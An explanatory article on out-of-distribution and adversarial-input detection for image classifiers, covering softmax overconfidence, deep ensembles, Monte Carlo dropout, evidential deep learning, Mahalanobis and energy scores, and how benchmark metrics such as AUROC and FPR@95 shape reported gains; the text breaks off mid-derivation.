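# Detecting out-of-distribution and adversarial inputs with learned uncertainty: the benchmarks and what reported gains show

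## What a detector of unfamiliar or tampered inputs does

An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes learned from labelled examples, and it cannot answer "none of these". *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie. Without some further check, the program will label the face as one of its dishes. This happens because the classifier relies on the closed-world assumption that every input will come from the same source as the training data. Out-of-distribution detection tries to do without this assumption by adding a second program, the detector, which examines each input and decides whether the classifier should answer. Researchers often offer the same detectors against adversarial examples, which are inputs that somebody has slightly altered to make the classifier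 err. In both cases they usually report progress as a percentage improvement over earlier detectors, and how much that percentage means depends on how they built the test.

### Why a classifier's confidence misleads

For each class, a neural network classifier outputs a number called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive numbers that sum to one, which people read as probabilities:

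$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a classifier with the classes cat, dog and horse gives a picture the logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. If a picture of a car produces the logits −8, −9 and −10, far lower for every class, the probabilities are still 67%, 24% and 9%, because softmax depends only on the differences between the logits. Softmax therefore removes any sign in the logits that the picture resembled none of the three classes. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison of detectors on pictures of plant diseases, tries to remedy this forced competition between classes by replacing softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each class.

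Softmax also magnifies differences between logits. Multiplying the first set of logits by five, to 10, 5 and 0, raises the probability of "cat" from 67% to 99.3%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute much of the overconfidence they saw to softmax's exponential growth. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, it gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used search algorithms to find images that no person could recognise but that networks labelled with 99.99% confidence, including one that looked like television static and was labelled a lion.

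For a large family of networks, very high confidence far from the training data is unavoidable. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many convex, flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If an input $x$ is scaled up to $\alpha x$, it therefore stays in one region once $\alpha$ is large enough. From there on, the gaps between the logits grow linearly with $\alpha$, and softmax drives the largest probability towards 100%. This holds for almost every $x$, under the mild condition that no two classes share the same linear part in that region.

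Images do not quite fit the theorem, because pixel values have a maximum, so Hein and colleagues also tested the construction on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They scaled up noise images until the network reached 99.9% confidence, which took a median factor of 8.1. When they projected the scaled noise back to valid pixel values, 99.9% of the images still received more than 95% confidence. The network's average confidence was lower on photographs of house numbers, at 80%, than on CIFAR-10 test images, at 95%. An average of 80% is far too high for images that belong to none of the ten classes, but a detector can use the difference.

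### Kinds of unfamiliar and altered input

For a CIFAR-10 classifier, a new photograph of a truck from the same collection is in-distribution (ID). An image from another source is out-of-distribution (OOD), and in most benchmarks it shows a class the classifier never learned, such as a mountain. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used suite of benchmarks, divides OOD images into two grades of difficulty, near-OOD and far-OOD. A small photograph of an apple is near-OOD because it shows a single object in much the same style as the training pictures, while a handwritten digit is far-OOD.

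Their formal definition shows why near-OOD images are hard to detect. Roughly, one distribution is OOD relative to another if nearly all of its probability falls where the other has none. The distributions are over image-label pairs, so an apple labelled "apple" is OOD for CIFAR-10 no matter how closely the image resembles the training data. But the detector receives only the image, so it can't use the label to tell them apart.

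Test data can differ from training data in two ways. In semantic shift, the set of classes changes, as when a system with no class for bicycles is shown a bicycle. In covariate shift, the known classes look different, as in a blurry photograph that still shows a dog. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs while the distribution of labels given an input stays the same.

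Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag a blurry photo of a dog when dogs are a familiar class. Zhang and colleagues count the photo as in-distribution (ID), so rejecting it is an error. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats new classes and changed image conditions as separate kinds of shift and describes a use for detectors of each. A system used at night may encounter only familiar classes and still make more errors, and its operator would want a warning. A detector built to flag new classes and one built to flag likely errors can therefore give different results for the same image, and both can be correct by their own standard.

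An adversarial example is an image $x' = x + \delta$, where the change $\delta$ is no larger than some small limit $\epsilon$ and the classifier gives $x'$ a different label from $x$. In the best-known example, a network classifies a panda as a gibbon after a change no viewer would notice. The example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) and is reprinted in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019). The 2014 paper's method moves every pixel by the same small amount, brightening or darkening each one depending on which would increase the classifier's error. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, these changes add up to shift the output by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels while $\epsilon$ stays fixed. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of a tenth of the pixel scale,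 one of the paper's networks mislabelled 87% of the altered images and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 97%.

Yang and colleagues classify adversarial examples as covariate shift because the alteration does not change what the picture shows. An altered picture of a panda still shows a panda, so it is not OOD under the semantic definition, but an operator would want the system to reject it.

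### Score, threshold, decision

A detector computes a detection score $S(x)$ for each input, with higher values for more suspect inputs, and compares it with a fixed threshold $\lambda$. If $S(x) \geq \lambda$, the system refuses the input or passes it to a person. Otherwise, it accepts the input and returns the classifier's label. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) calls a score from a trained classifier plus a threshold the dominant design in the field, though it uses the opposite sign, so low scores indicate suspect inputs.

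The simplest score uses what softmax has already produced. The maximum softmax probability is the largest of the $p_k$, and its negative serves as the detection score:

$$S(x) = -\max_k p_k$$

With a threshold of −0.8, the system refuses the picture with logits 2, 1 and 0, which scores −0.67, and accepts the one with logits 10, 5 and 0, which scores −0.993. If the threshold is raised, the system accepts more ID images but also more unfamiliar ones. A common compromise is the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images.

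Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this score as a baseline, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and with turning existing datasets into tests of it. Their main finding was that softmax probabilities are unreliable as probabilities but still useful for ranking inputs. A CIFAR-10 classifier gave photographs of scenes, such as landscapes and rooms, an average confidence of 72%, but a random scene still scored as more suspect than a random CIFAR-10 test image 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The ranking was weaker when the unfamiliar data was close to the training data. For a program trained to label parts of speech in the *Wall Street Journal*, words from weblogs scored as more suspect than words from the newspaper only 61% of the time.

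Later methods compute a score directly from the logits or from the network's inner layers. Ten years on, *VOLTA* (2026) still describes maximum softmax probability as the simplest and most widely used baseline. It also notes that many scores that detect OOD images better are worse at telling the classifier's correct answers on ID images from its wrong ones. Such a score may be no improvement for an operator who wants to catch errors of every kind.

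### One detector for two problems

Hendrycks and Gimpel left adversarial examples to a separate paper. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) made the early case for treating them together with out-of-distribution inputs, in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They argued that both lie far from the training data, out-of-distribution inputs "statistically" and adversarial ones "adversarially", so a good measure of distance should catch both. Their score measures how far an input lies from the nearest class in the network's inner layers. They tested it on images from other datasets and on images altered by four published attacks, and it beat the leading specialised detector for each kind of input in nearly every comparison.

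An adversarial image is constructed to be very close to a real one, so it can be far from the training data only in the network's internal representation. Experiments are needed to show whether it is far there.

There are also practical reasons for a joint detector. Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Data*, a survey of work on both problems, point out that one mechanism costs less to run and maintain than two, and that a fraud detector or a self-driving car may face both kinds of input. Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, also include ordinary misclassifications, arguing that the classifier's answer is unreliable in all three cases. Barker et al. (2026) make a recent claim to handle both OOD and adversarial inputs in *Robust Adversarial Quantification via Conflict-Aware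 Evidential Deep Learning*, where they report cutting coverage, the share of inputs the system accepts, by up to about 55% on OOD data and up to about 90% on adversarial data.

An important difference for testing is that attackers can adapt their inputs to the detector, whereas merely unfamiliar inputs don't depend on it. A detector that refuses 90% of house-number photographs today will refuse about 90% of similar ones next year, even if its inventor publishes the code. But an attacker can read that code and choose a different image to evade the detector.

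Maximum softmax probability fails even against an attack that isn't designed to evade it. Hein and colleagues ran a standard attack on test images for their CIFAR-10 network, changing each pixel by at most a tenth of the brightness range. The network's average confidence rounded to 100% on the altered images, compared with 95% on the originals. A threshold that accepted 95% of the originals also accepted essentially all the altered images. The attack maximized the probability of a wrong class, and a detector based on this score accepts images with a high maximum probability.

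A score built on something else may resist that attack, but an attacker can target the new score too. Karunanayake and colleagues describe the usual method, which is to follow the gradient of the detection score instead of the gradient of the classifier's error. The attacker can use it to get an unfamiliar image accepted or a genuine one rejected. Their survey groups detectors for both problems under "unified robustness", but its definition of that term covers only attacks on the classifier, so a detector can meet the definition and still be vulnerable to an attack on its own score.

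### The choices behind a reported gain

Lee and colleagues' headline gain on OOD images comes from one pair of datasets and a comparison with one other detector. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-100, a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10, and used scenes from the LSUN dataset as the OOD images. Their detector refused 90.9% of the scenes, compared with 45.6% for ODIN, an earlier detector that sharpens the softmax output before reading it.

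Part of that gain comes from the score, which measures distance in the inner layers. The size of the gain also depends on the metric. The figures above give the share of OOD images rejected at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, and they differ by 45 points. The same two detectors differ by less than 13 points in AUROC, the probability that a random OOD image scores as more suspect than a random ID one (85.6% and 98.2%).

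*Beyond the Class Subspace* reports that detectors that do well on the usual varied collections of photographs do worse when trained only on images from one narrow domain, such as medical scans.

Lee and colleagues tuned their detector on 1,000 CIFAR-100 images and 1,000 LSUN scenes, so it had already seen the kind of image it would have to reject. When they tuned it on adversarial images instead, it rejected 56.6% of the scenes, more than a third below the headline figure. It still beat ODIN, which fell to 31.6% when tuned the same way. Zhang and colleagues later compared some forty methods under a common protocol, using tuning images from classes that did not appear in the test. In that comparison, Lee and colleagues' method did worse than plain maximum softmax probability on all four benchmarks, for both near-OOD and far-OOD images.

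Fitting a detector on the same OOD dataset it will be tested on can make a loss in performance look like a gain. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) compared detectors fitted this way with detectors fitted on other OOD datasets. On CIFAR-100, replacing a score that needs no fitting with a flexible fitted one raised the AUROC by 13.7 points when the fitting used the test's OOD dataset, and lowered it by 6.1 points when it used other OOD datasets. The second setup is closer to ordinary use, where unfamiliar images come from a source the detector was not fitted on.

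Results on adversarial examples also depend on the attack. A detector can be tested on the attack it was tuned on, on an attack new to it, or on an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the detector to fool both it and the classifier. *USAD* (2026), which looks for signs of tampering in whole batches of images, reports results on unseen, adaptive and transfer attacks. In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares the inputs on one network and uses them on another. A detector's result on the weakest of these tests gives little indication of how it would perform on the hardest.

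## How a network is made to report uncertainty

A classifier of cats and dogs may give 50% to each class for two very different photographs, one of an animal too blurred for anyone to identify and one of a car. Uncertainty about the blurred animal is aleatoric, because the photograph itself is ambiguous and more training data would not settle it. The car produces epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge that more data could supply. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) associates high epistemic uncertainty with inputs that differ greatly from the training data, so a detector of unfamiliar images should respond mainly to that kind. A single list of class probabilities cannot separate the two. Researchers therefore compute several lists, or a distribution over lists, or take a measurement from inside the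 network before softmax discards information.

### Several networks, or one network several times

The simplest way to get several lists of probabilities is to train several networks. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train $M$ networks of the same design on the same data, each with its own random starting weights and its own random ordering of the examples. Every input goes through all $M$ networks, and the ensemble's output is the average of their probabilities:

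$$\bar p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p^{(m)}$$

"Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles" suggests averaging the predictions of $M = 5$ networks. Training each network on its own random resample of the data, a common way to make ensemble members differ, gave worse results. Such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, averaging five networks cut the classification error from 22.2% to 19.1%, and averaging ten cut it only to 18.7%. An ensemble takes $M$ times as much training, memory and computation per input as a single network.

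Monte Carlo dropout estimates uncertainty without extra training. Dropout is a common training technique that switches off a random subset of the network's units at each step, and engineers normally switch them all back on after training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, leave dropout running, pass the same input through the network $T$ times and average the results. Each pass switches off different units, so the outputs vary. The method works on any network already trained with dropout and needs only one network in memory, but it takes $T$ passes per input, which can run in parallel.

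Gal and Ghahramani proved that Monte Carlo dropout approximates Bayesian inference in a deep Gaussian process, which gives the spread of the outputs a formal meaning as uncertainty about the weights. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues doubted that this interpretation holds when the dropout rate isn't tuned on the training data, because Bayesian uncertainty has to depend on the data. They preferred to view dropout as an ensemble whose members share weights. To compare dropout with an ensemble of separate networks, they trained both on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, then showed them letters. The ensemble's uncertainty rose much faster as they added networks than dropout's did as they added passes, and dropout remained almost certain about some letters. The ensemble's networks agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

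To separate the two kinds of uncertainty, researchers measure the entropy of each list of probabilities, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$. It is 0 bits when one class has all the probability and 1 bit when two classes have half each. The entropy of the average splits exactly into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p^{(m)})}_{\text{expected entropy}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

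*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) traces the identity back to 1965 and calls it standard for detecting OOD inputs. In it, expected entropy represents aleatoric uncertainty and mutual information represents epistemic uncertainty.

If both networks in a two-network ensemble give a picture 50% cat and 50% dog, their average is also 50/50 and the total entropy is 1 bit. Each network's own entropy is also 1 bit, so the mutual information is zero. If one network instead gives a second picture 99% cat and the other gives it 99% dog, the average and the total are unchanged, but each network's entropy is only 0.08 bits, which leaves 0.92 bits of mutual information. A detector that used the total, or the maximum probability of the average, would give both pictures the same score. Mutual information is high only for the second picture, where the networks disagree.

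Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, studied why mutual information seems to work well on adversarial images. They also identified ways Monte Carlo dropout fails and proposed ensembles of probabilistic models as an improvement.

*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists known defects of mutual information as a measure of ignorance. One is that it does not reach its maximum under complete ignorance. With two classes, it is 1 bit when half the networks are certain of one class and half are certain of the other. Complete ignorance would be better described by treating every split of probability between the classes, from 0/100 to 100/0, as equally likely, but that gives only 0.28 bits because most of those splits leave the class uncertain. The paper also cites evidence that existing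 estimators perform close to chance once the data contain appreciable noise. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) still uses mutual information because it is widely used and works well in practice, but acknowledges that the two kinds of uncertainty often cannot be cleanly separated.

### Evidential deep learning

Evidential deep learning (EDL) produces a distribution over lists of probabilities from one pass through one network. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, removed the softmax and put in its place a function whose outputs are never negative. They treat each output $e_k$ as the amount of evidence for class $k$, which Gao and colleagues compare to a number of observations of that class. The rest is arithmetic on the evidence for the $K$ classes:

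$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad S = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k, \qquad \hat p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}$$

The numbers $\alpha_k$ define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities that sum to one. When every $\alpha_k$ is 1, all lists are equally likely. As evidence accumulates, the distribution narrows around its mean, the expected probabilities $\hat p_k$. The uncertainty $u$, or vacuity, equals 1 when there is no evidence and falls towards 0 as the total evidence grows. It comes from subjective logic, a formalism in which belief is divided among the possible answers and "I do not know", and $u$ is the share given to "I do not know".

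Four cases for a classifier of cats, dogs and horses show how the quantities behave:

| Evidence for cat, dog, horse | $\alpha$ | $S$ | Expected probabilities | $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27, 0, 0 | 28, 1, 1 | 30 | 93%, 3%, 3% | 0.10 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 2, 1, 1 | 4 | 50%, 25%, 25% | 0.75 |
| 9, 9, 9 | 10, 10, 10 | 30 | 33% each | 0.10 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 33% each | 1.00 |

Strong evidence for a cat gives a confident answer and low uncertainty $u$, while weak evidence gives the same answer with high uncertainty. If every class has evidence of 9, the expected probabilities are the same as with no evidence, but $u$ is as low as with strong evidence for a cat, because $u$ depends only on the total evidence and not on whether that evidence conflicts.

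Sensoy and colleagues train the network with a squared-error loss and a penalty. For one image, with $y_k$ equal to 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[(y_k - \hat p_k)^2 + \frac{\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)}{S+1}\right] + \lambda_t\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\mathrm{Dir}(\tilde\alpha)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\big]$$

The bracket is the average squared distance between the correct answer and a list of probabilities drawn from the Dirichlet distribution. Its first term is the error of the expected probabilities, and its second is their variance, which shrinks as evidence grows. In the penalty, $\tilde\alpha$ is a copy of $\alpha$ with the correct class reset to 1, so that only evidence for wrong classes counts. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the distribution is from the flat one that represents no evidence. The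 weight $\lambda_t = \min(1, t/10)$ rises over the first ten rounds of training, because a full penalty from the start could push the network toward the flat distribution on images that it might later learn to classify.

If the picture is a cat, the loss is 0.01 for the strong evidence in the first row of the table and 0.50 for the weak evidence in the second, and the penalty is zero in both cases. Without the penalty, evidence of 9 for every class would give a loss of 0.69, less than the 0.83 for no evidence, because the extra evidence reduces the variance but leaves the expected probabilities unchanged. At full weight, the penalty adds 2.2 to the loss when every class has evidence of 9 and nothing when there is no evidence. The network therefore lowers its loss by withdrawing evidence from training images it cannot classify, as Sensoy and colleagues intended.

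Both parts of the loss apply only to labelled training images, so nothing in it requires low evidence for an image of an unknown class. Sensoy and colleagues describe how a network might learn to treat a large circle as evidence for the digit zero, and a circle in an unfamiliar image could have the same effect. Gao and colleagues cite a finding that standard EDL lowers its confidence on images near a class boundary but keeps it high on OOD images. Whether $u$ measures epistemic uncertainty at all is also disputed, because *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) builds on proofs that the uncertainty EDL learns need not vanish even with infinite data.

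In the first tests of evidential deep learning (EDL), Sensoy and colleagues trained a small network on five of CIFAR-10's classes and tested it on the other five. EDL gave the unknown classes much higher uncertainty than ordinary softmax, Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble or three Bayesian networks did. Its accuracy on the known classes was 83%, compared with 76% for softmax, 79% for the ensemble and 84% for dropout. The other methods don't produce EDL's uncertainty score $u$, so the comparison measured uncertainty by the entropy of the expected probabilities for every method, including EDL. The result therefore supports EDL's training method more than it supports using $u$ to detect unknown classes.

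EDL needs a single pass per input and hardly any extra computation, but the classifier has to be trained with the new loss. Later work has questioned several parts of the original design, including Sensoy and colleagues' use of ReLU to keep the evidence non-negative. With ReLU, the network learns nothing from a training image for which all its outputs are negative. According to Gao and colleagues, most recent versions use smoother functions for this reason.

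Chen, Gao and Xu (2024), in *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning*, argue for dropping both the variance term and the penalty. The variance term favours unlimited evidence for the correct class, which encourages overconfidence, and the penalty erases information carried by the amount of evidence. They also object to adding 1 to the evidence for every class. In a problem with 100 classes, 100 units of evidence for one class and none for the rest give that class an expected probability of only 50.5%, and $u$ is still 0.5. With three classes, the same evidence gives an expected probability of 98% and a $u$ of 0.03. Chen and colleagues make the added amount adjustable and train only the expected probabilities.

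A difference in the number of classes can also distort a test. In *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning*, McNamara (2026) tested EDL on Llama3-8B, a language model fine-tuned to answer four-option multiple-choice questions. The OOD data were questions from another collection. Vacuity separated the two collections with an AUROC of 57.0%, little better than chance. When McNamara added a fifth option with zero evidence to the OOD questions only, the model's predictions did not change, but the AUROC rose to 84.2%. Adding the empty option to both collections did not change the original AUROC. An empty class adds 1 to both $K$ and $S$, which raises the vacuity $u$ whenever there is any evidence. For the clear cat in the table, $u$ would rise from 3/30 to 4/31, or from 0.10 to 0.13.

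The published code of an EDL variant for language models had the same mismatch, counting five options for OOD questions that had four. When McNamara corrected the count, the AUROC on one collection fell from 94.7% to 64.2%. Image benchmarks normally don't have this problem, because a classifier has the same classes for every image.

### Which measure fits the loss

A Dirichlet distribution offers several measures of uncertainty besides $u$. One is mutual information, computed as it is for an ensemble but by averaging over the distribution instead of over ensemble members. Another is differential entropy, which measures how spread out the distribution is. *Stop Guessing* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing the measure to match the training loss, on the principle that a valid measure should decrease as an image approaches the optimum of that loss.

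Another evidential loss is the expected cross-entropy, which for an image of class $y$ is $\psi(S) - \psi(\alpha_y)$. The digamma function $\psi$ is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers, so the loss is low when $\alpha_y$ makes up most of the total $S$. Li and colleagues show that minimising this loss tends to widen the margin between the evidence for the correct class and that for the others. Support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, maximise a similar margin by design.

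Vacuity fails their principle. Papernotes' *Stop Guessing*, an online summary of the paper, gives a counterexample with two images of the first of three classes, for which the network outputs $\alpha = (10, 1, 1)$ and $\alpha = (10, 10, 1)$. The losses are 0.19 and 0.77, so the first image is much closer to the optimum. But its vacuity is 3/12, or 0.25, and the second image's is only 3/21, or 0.14. The replacement that Li and colleagues propose is the margin itself, where $\hat y$ is the predicted class:

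$$\mathrm{MPU} = (K-1)\,\alpha_{\hat y} - \sum_{j \neq \hat y} \alpha_j$$

Larger values mean more certainty, so a detector would use the negative of this value. The two images get 18 and 9, which is the order the losses require.

Papernotes also gives results for several measures on a single network, trained on CIFAR-10 with this loss and no penalty. With photographs of house numbers as the OOD data, vacuity reached 49.0% on AUPR, a ranking metric like AUROC on which higher is better. Mutual information reached 84.3%, differential entropy 87.32% and the new margin 87.36%. The new margin therefore scored 38 points above vacuity but only 0.04 points above differential entropy, an existing measure. These figures are good evidence against using vacuity with this loss, but weak evidence for the new margin in particular.

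The principle also has limits. It compares training images, which all have a correct class, but an unfamiliar image has none. It also counts conflicting evidence as uncertainty, whereas vacuity was designed to measure only missing evidence. Finally, according to Papernotes, the ranking of the measures changes when the network is trained with a different loss.

### Prior Networks and Posterior Networks

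Chen and colleagues group EDL with Prior Networks and Posterior Networks in a family of methods that output a Dirichlet distribution. These methods differ mainly in where the network learns to be uncertain.

A Prior Network trains on OOD images as well as ID ones. For an ID image, the target is a Dirichlet distribution concentrated on the correct class, and for an OOD image it is the flat distribution. This gives the network explicit examples of when to be uncertain, which standard EDL lacks. However, it requires a collection of OOD images, and the network may learn to recognise that collection while remaining confident about other unfamiliar images. Some versions of EDL also train on OOD images and carry the same risk. Gao and colleagues describe one that encourages high vacuity on a prepared set and another that generates its own OOD images.

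A Posterior Network needs no OOD images for training. It turns each image into a short vector and fits a probability density to the training vectors of each class. The evidence for a class is the density at the new image's vector, multiplied by the number of training images in that class. Far from all the training vectors, the densities and the evidence are close to zero, so the network is uncertain there by design. An unfamiliar image can still receive strong evidence if the network maps it to a region with many training vectors.

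### Scores from an ordinary classifier

Post-hoc scores need no new loss and no retraining. The energy score uses the same logits as maximum softmax probability:

$$S(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

The energy score keeps the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. The logits 2, 1 and 0 have an energy of −2.4, and the car's logits of −8, −9 and −10 have an energy of 7.6, so an energy-based detector would rate the car as far more suspect. But ordinary training does not directly control that level, because its loss depends only on the softmax probabilities. Energy therefore works to the extent that familiar images happen to produce higher logits. Computing it takes a single pass and one line of arithmetic.

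Mahalanobis distance, on which Lee and colleagues built their 2018 detector, uses the network's inner layers. Let $\phi(x)$ be the feature vector, the list of numbers that the last inner layer passes on to the logits. From the training images, one computes the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of every class and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how the features vary around those means. The score is the distance to the nearest class:

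$$S(x) = \min_c\; (\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

The covariance matrix makes a deviation count for more in directions where the training features vary little. Suppose the variance is 4 in one direction and 0.25 in another. A vector two units from the mean scores 2²/4 = 1 if it deviates in the first direction and 2²/0.25 = 16 if it deviates in the second. Scoring an input takes one forward pass and a comparison with every class mean. Computing the means and covariance beforehand takes one run through the labelled training data, which an operator with only the finished classifier may not have.

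Mahalanobis++, from 2025, makes one change, dividing every feature vector by its own length before computing the means, the covariance and the distance. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8), for example, both become (0.6, 0.8). Without this step, an ordinary picture with an unusually long feature vector can lie far from every class mean even if the vector points in a familiar direction. The division also discards any information in the length that might have helped detect unfamiliar pictures.

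Lee and Kang divide the distance to the nearest class by the variance of the distances to all the classes. An image much closer to one class than to the others produces a large variance and so a lower score. Their ratio has no constant to tune, and it outperformed Mahalanobis++ on 16 of 17 networks.

### Learned uncertainty and ordinary training

The methods differ in whether training shapes the uncertainty itself or only the classification:

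| Method | What training adjusts | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Each network's class probabilities | $M$ trained networks, $M$ passes |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Class probabilities, with dropout | $T$ passes |
| EDL | A distribution over class probabilities, on ID images | New training, one pass |
| Prior Network | The same kind of distribution, on ID and OOD images | New training, OOD images, one pass |
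| Posterior Network | The same kind of distribution, through fitted densities | New training, one pass |
| Energy | Class probabilities | One pass |
| Mahalanobis distance and Mahalanobis++ | Class probabilities | One pass, after one run through the training data |

Only EDL, Prior Networks and Posterior Networks learn uncertainty in the sense that their loss acts on a distribution over probabilities. Ensemble members learn to classify, and nothing in their training makes them disagree about unfamiliar images. Energy and Mahalanobis distance are computed from a classifier that was not trained for detection. *Quantifying Adversarial Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning using Conflict Resolution* (Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou, 2025) combines learned uncertainty with a post-hoc, conflict-aware step added to an already trained evidential network.

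Benchmarks can still rank all these scores together, because a metric such as AUROC depends only on how each score orders the inputs. A vacuity of 0.75, a mutual information of 0.92 bits and a distance of 16 therefore don't need a common scale. The ranking doesn't take into account whether a score was trained as uncertainty, and a high rank does not show that a score measures ignorance.

Comparisons between learned and post-hoc scores also tend to change both the training and the score. An evidential network's vacuity and an ordinary network's energy come from classifiers with different accuracy and inner layers, so a gap between them may be due to either change. The CIFAR-10 comparison of evidential measures avoided this problem by computing every measure on the same network.

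## The metrics, and how one gain yields several percentages

A benchmark runs a detector on one set of ID inputs and one set of OOD inputs and records a score for each input. The common metrics all summarise how much the two sets of scores overlap, but they weigh the overlap differently, so the same improvement can appear as 5% in one paper and 50% in another.

### Four ways to summarise two sets of scores

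At a threshold $\lambda$, the detector's coverage on each set is the share of inputs it accepts:

$$C_{\text{ID}}(\lambda) = P(S < \lambda \mid \text{ID}), \qquad C_{\text{OOD}}(\lambda) = P(S < \lambda \mid \text{OOD})$$

When a detector refuses an input, the refusal is a false alarm if the input is in-distribution (ID) and a detection if it is out-of-distribution (OOD). Coverage is the share of inputs the detector accepts, and some papers report ID and OOD coverage at one threshold. FPR@95 is the OOD coverage at the threshold where ID coverage is 95%.

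AUROC takes in all thresholds. Plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as $\lambda$ moves gives a curve, and AUROC is the area under it. That area equals the probability of ranking a random pair correctly, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) gives half credit for ties:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(S_{\text{OOD}} > S_{\text{ID}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(S_{\text{OOD}} = S_{\text{ID}})$$

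Suppose four ID images score 1, 2, 3 and 6, and three OOD images score 4, 5 and 7. The OOD image has the higher score in 10 of the 12 ID–OOD pairs, so the AUROC is 83%.

Precision is the share of alarms that are right. AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, is the average of the precisions at each OOD input, going down the list from the most suspect input. In the example, the precisions are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/4, so the AUPR is 81%. If the test set held every ID image twice, the AUROC would still be 83%, but the precisions would be 1/1, 2/4 and 3/5, and the AUPR would drop to 70%. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* therefore reports AUPR separately for each share of OOD inputs in the test set.

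### Which class counts as positive

Papers differ on which class is positive in FPR@95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. The original ODIN paper, *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), counts ID images as positive, so its false positives are OOD images that the detector accepts. Zhang and colleagues follow Hendrycks and Gimpel in counting OOD images as positive. Under that convention, FPR@95 would literally mean the share of ID inputs flagged when the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs. *What Information Matters?* (2026), on graph data, and *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a reinforcement learning benchmark, both define it that way. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical imaging benchmarks, calls OOD images positive but sets the threshold at 95% of ID images. *GOLD* (2025) gives both definitions in one passage.

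The two definitions agree only when the score distributions are mirror images. Suppose ID scores follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD scores follow a wider one with mean 3 and standard deviation 2. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs also accepts 25% of OOD inputs. A threshold that flags 95% of OOD inputs also flags 61% of ID inputs. If one paper reported the 25% and another the 61%, a reader would see a large difference even though the detectors were identical.

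AUROC is 91% whether ID or OOD is the positive class. AUPR depends on that choice, so many papers report it both ways, and *OpenMIBOOD* combines the two values in a harmonic mean. If 1% of inputs are OOD, even a random score gets an AUPR of about 99% when ID is the positive class.

### Converting AUROC to FPR@95

No exact conversion exists without an assumption about the shape of the scores. The simplest assumption is that ID scores have a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD scores have the same distribution moved up by $d'$. The difference between a random OOD score and a random ID score then has mean $d'$ and variance 2. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative Gaussian distribution, it follows that

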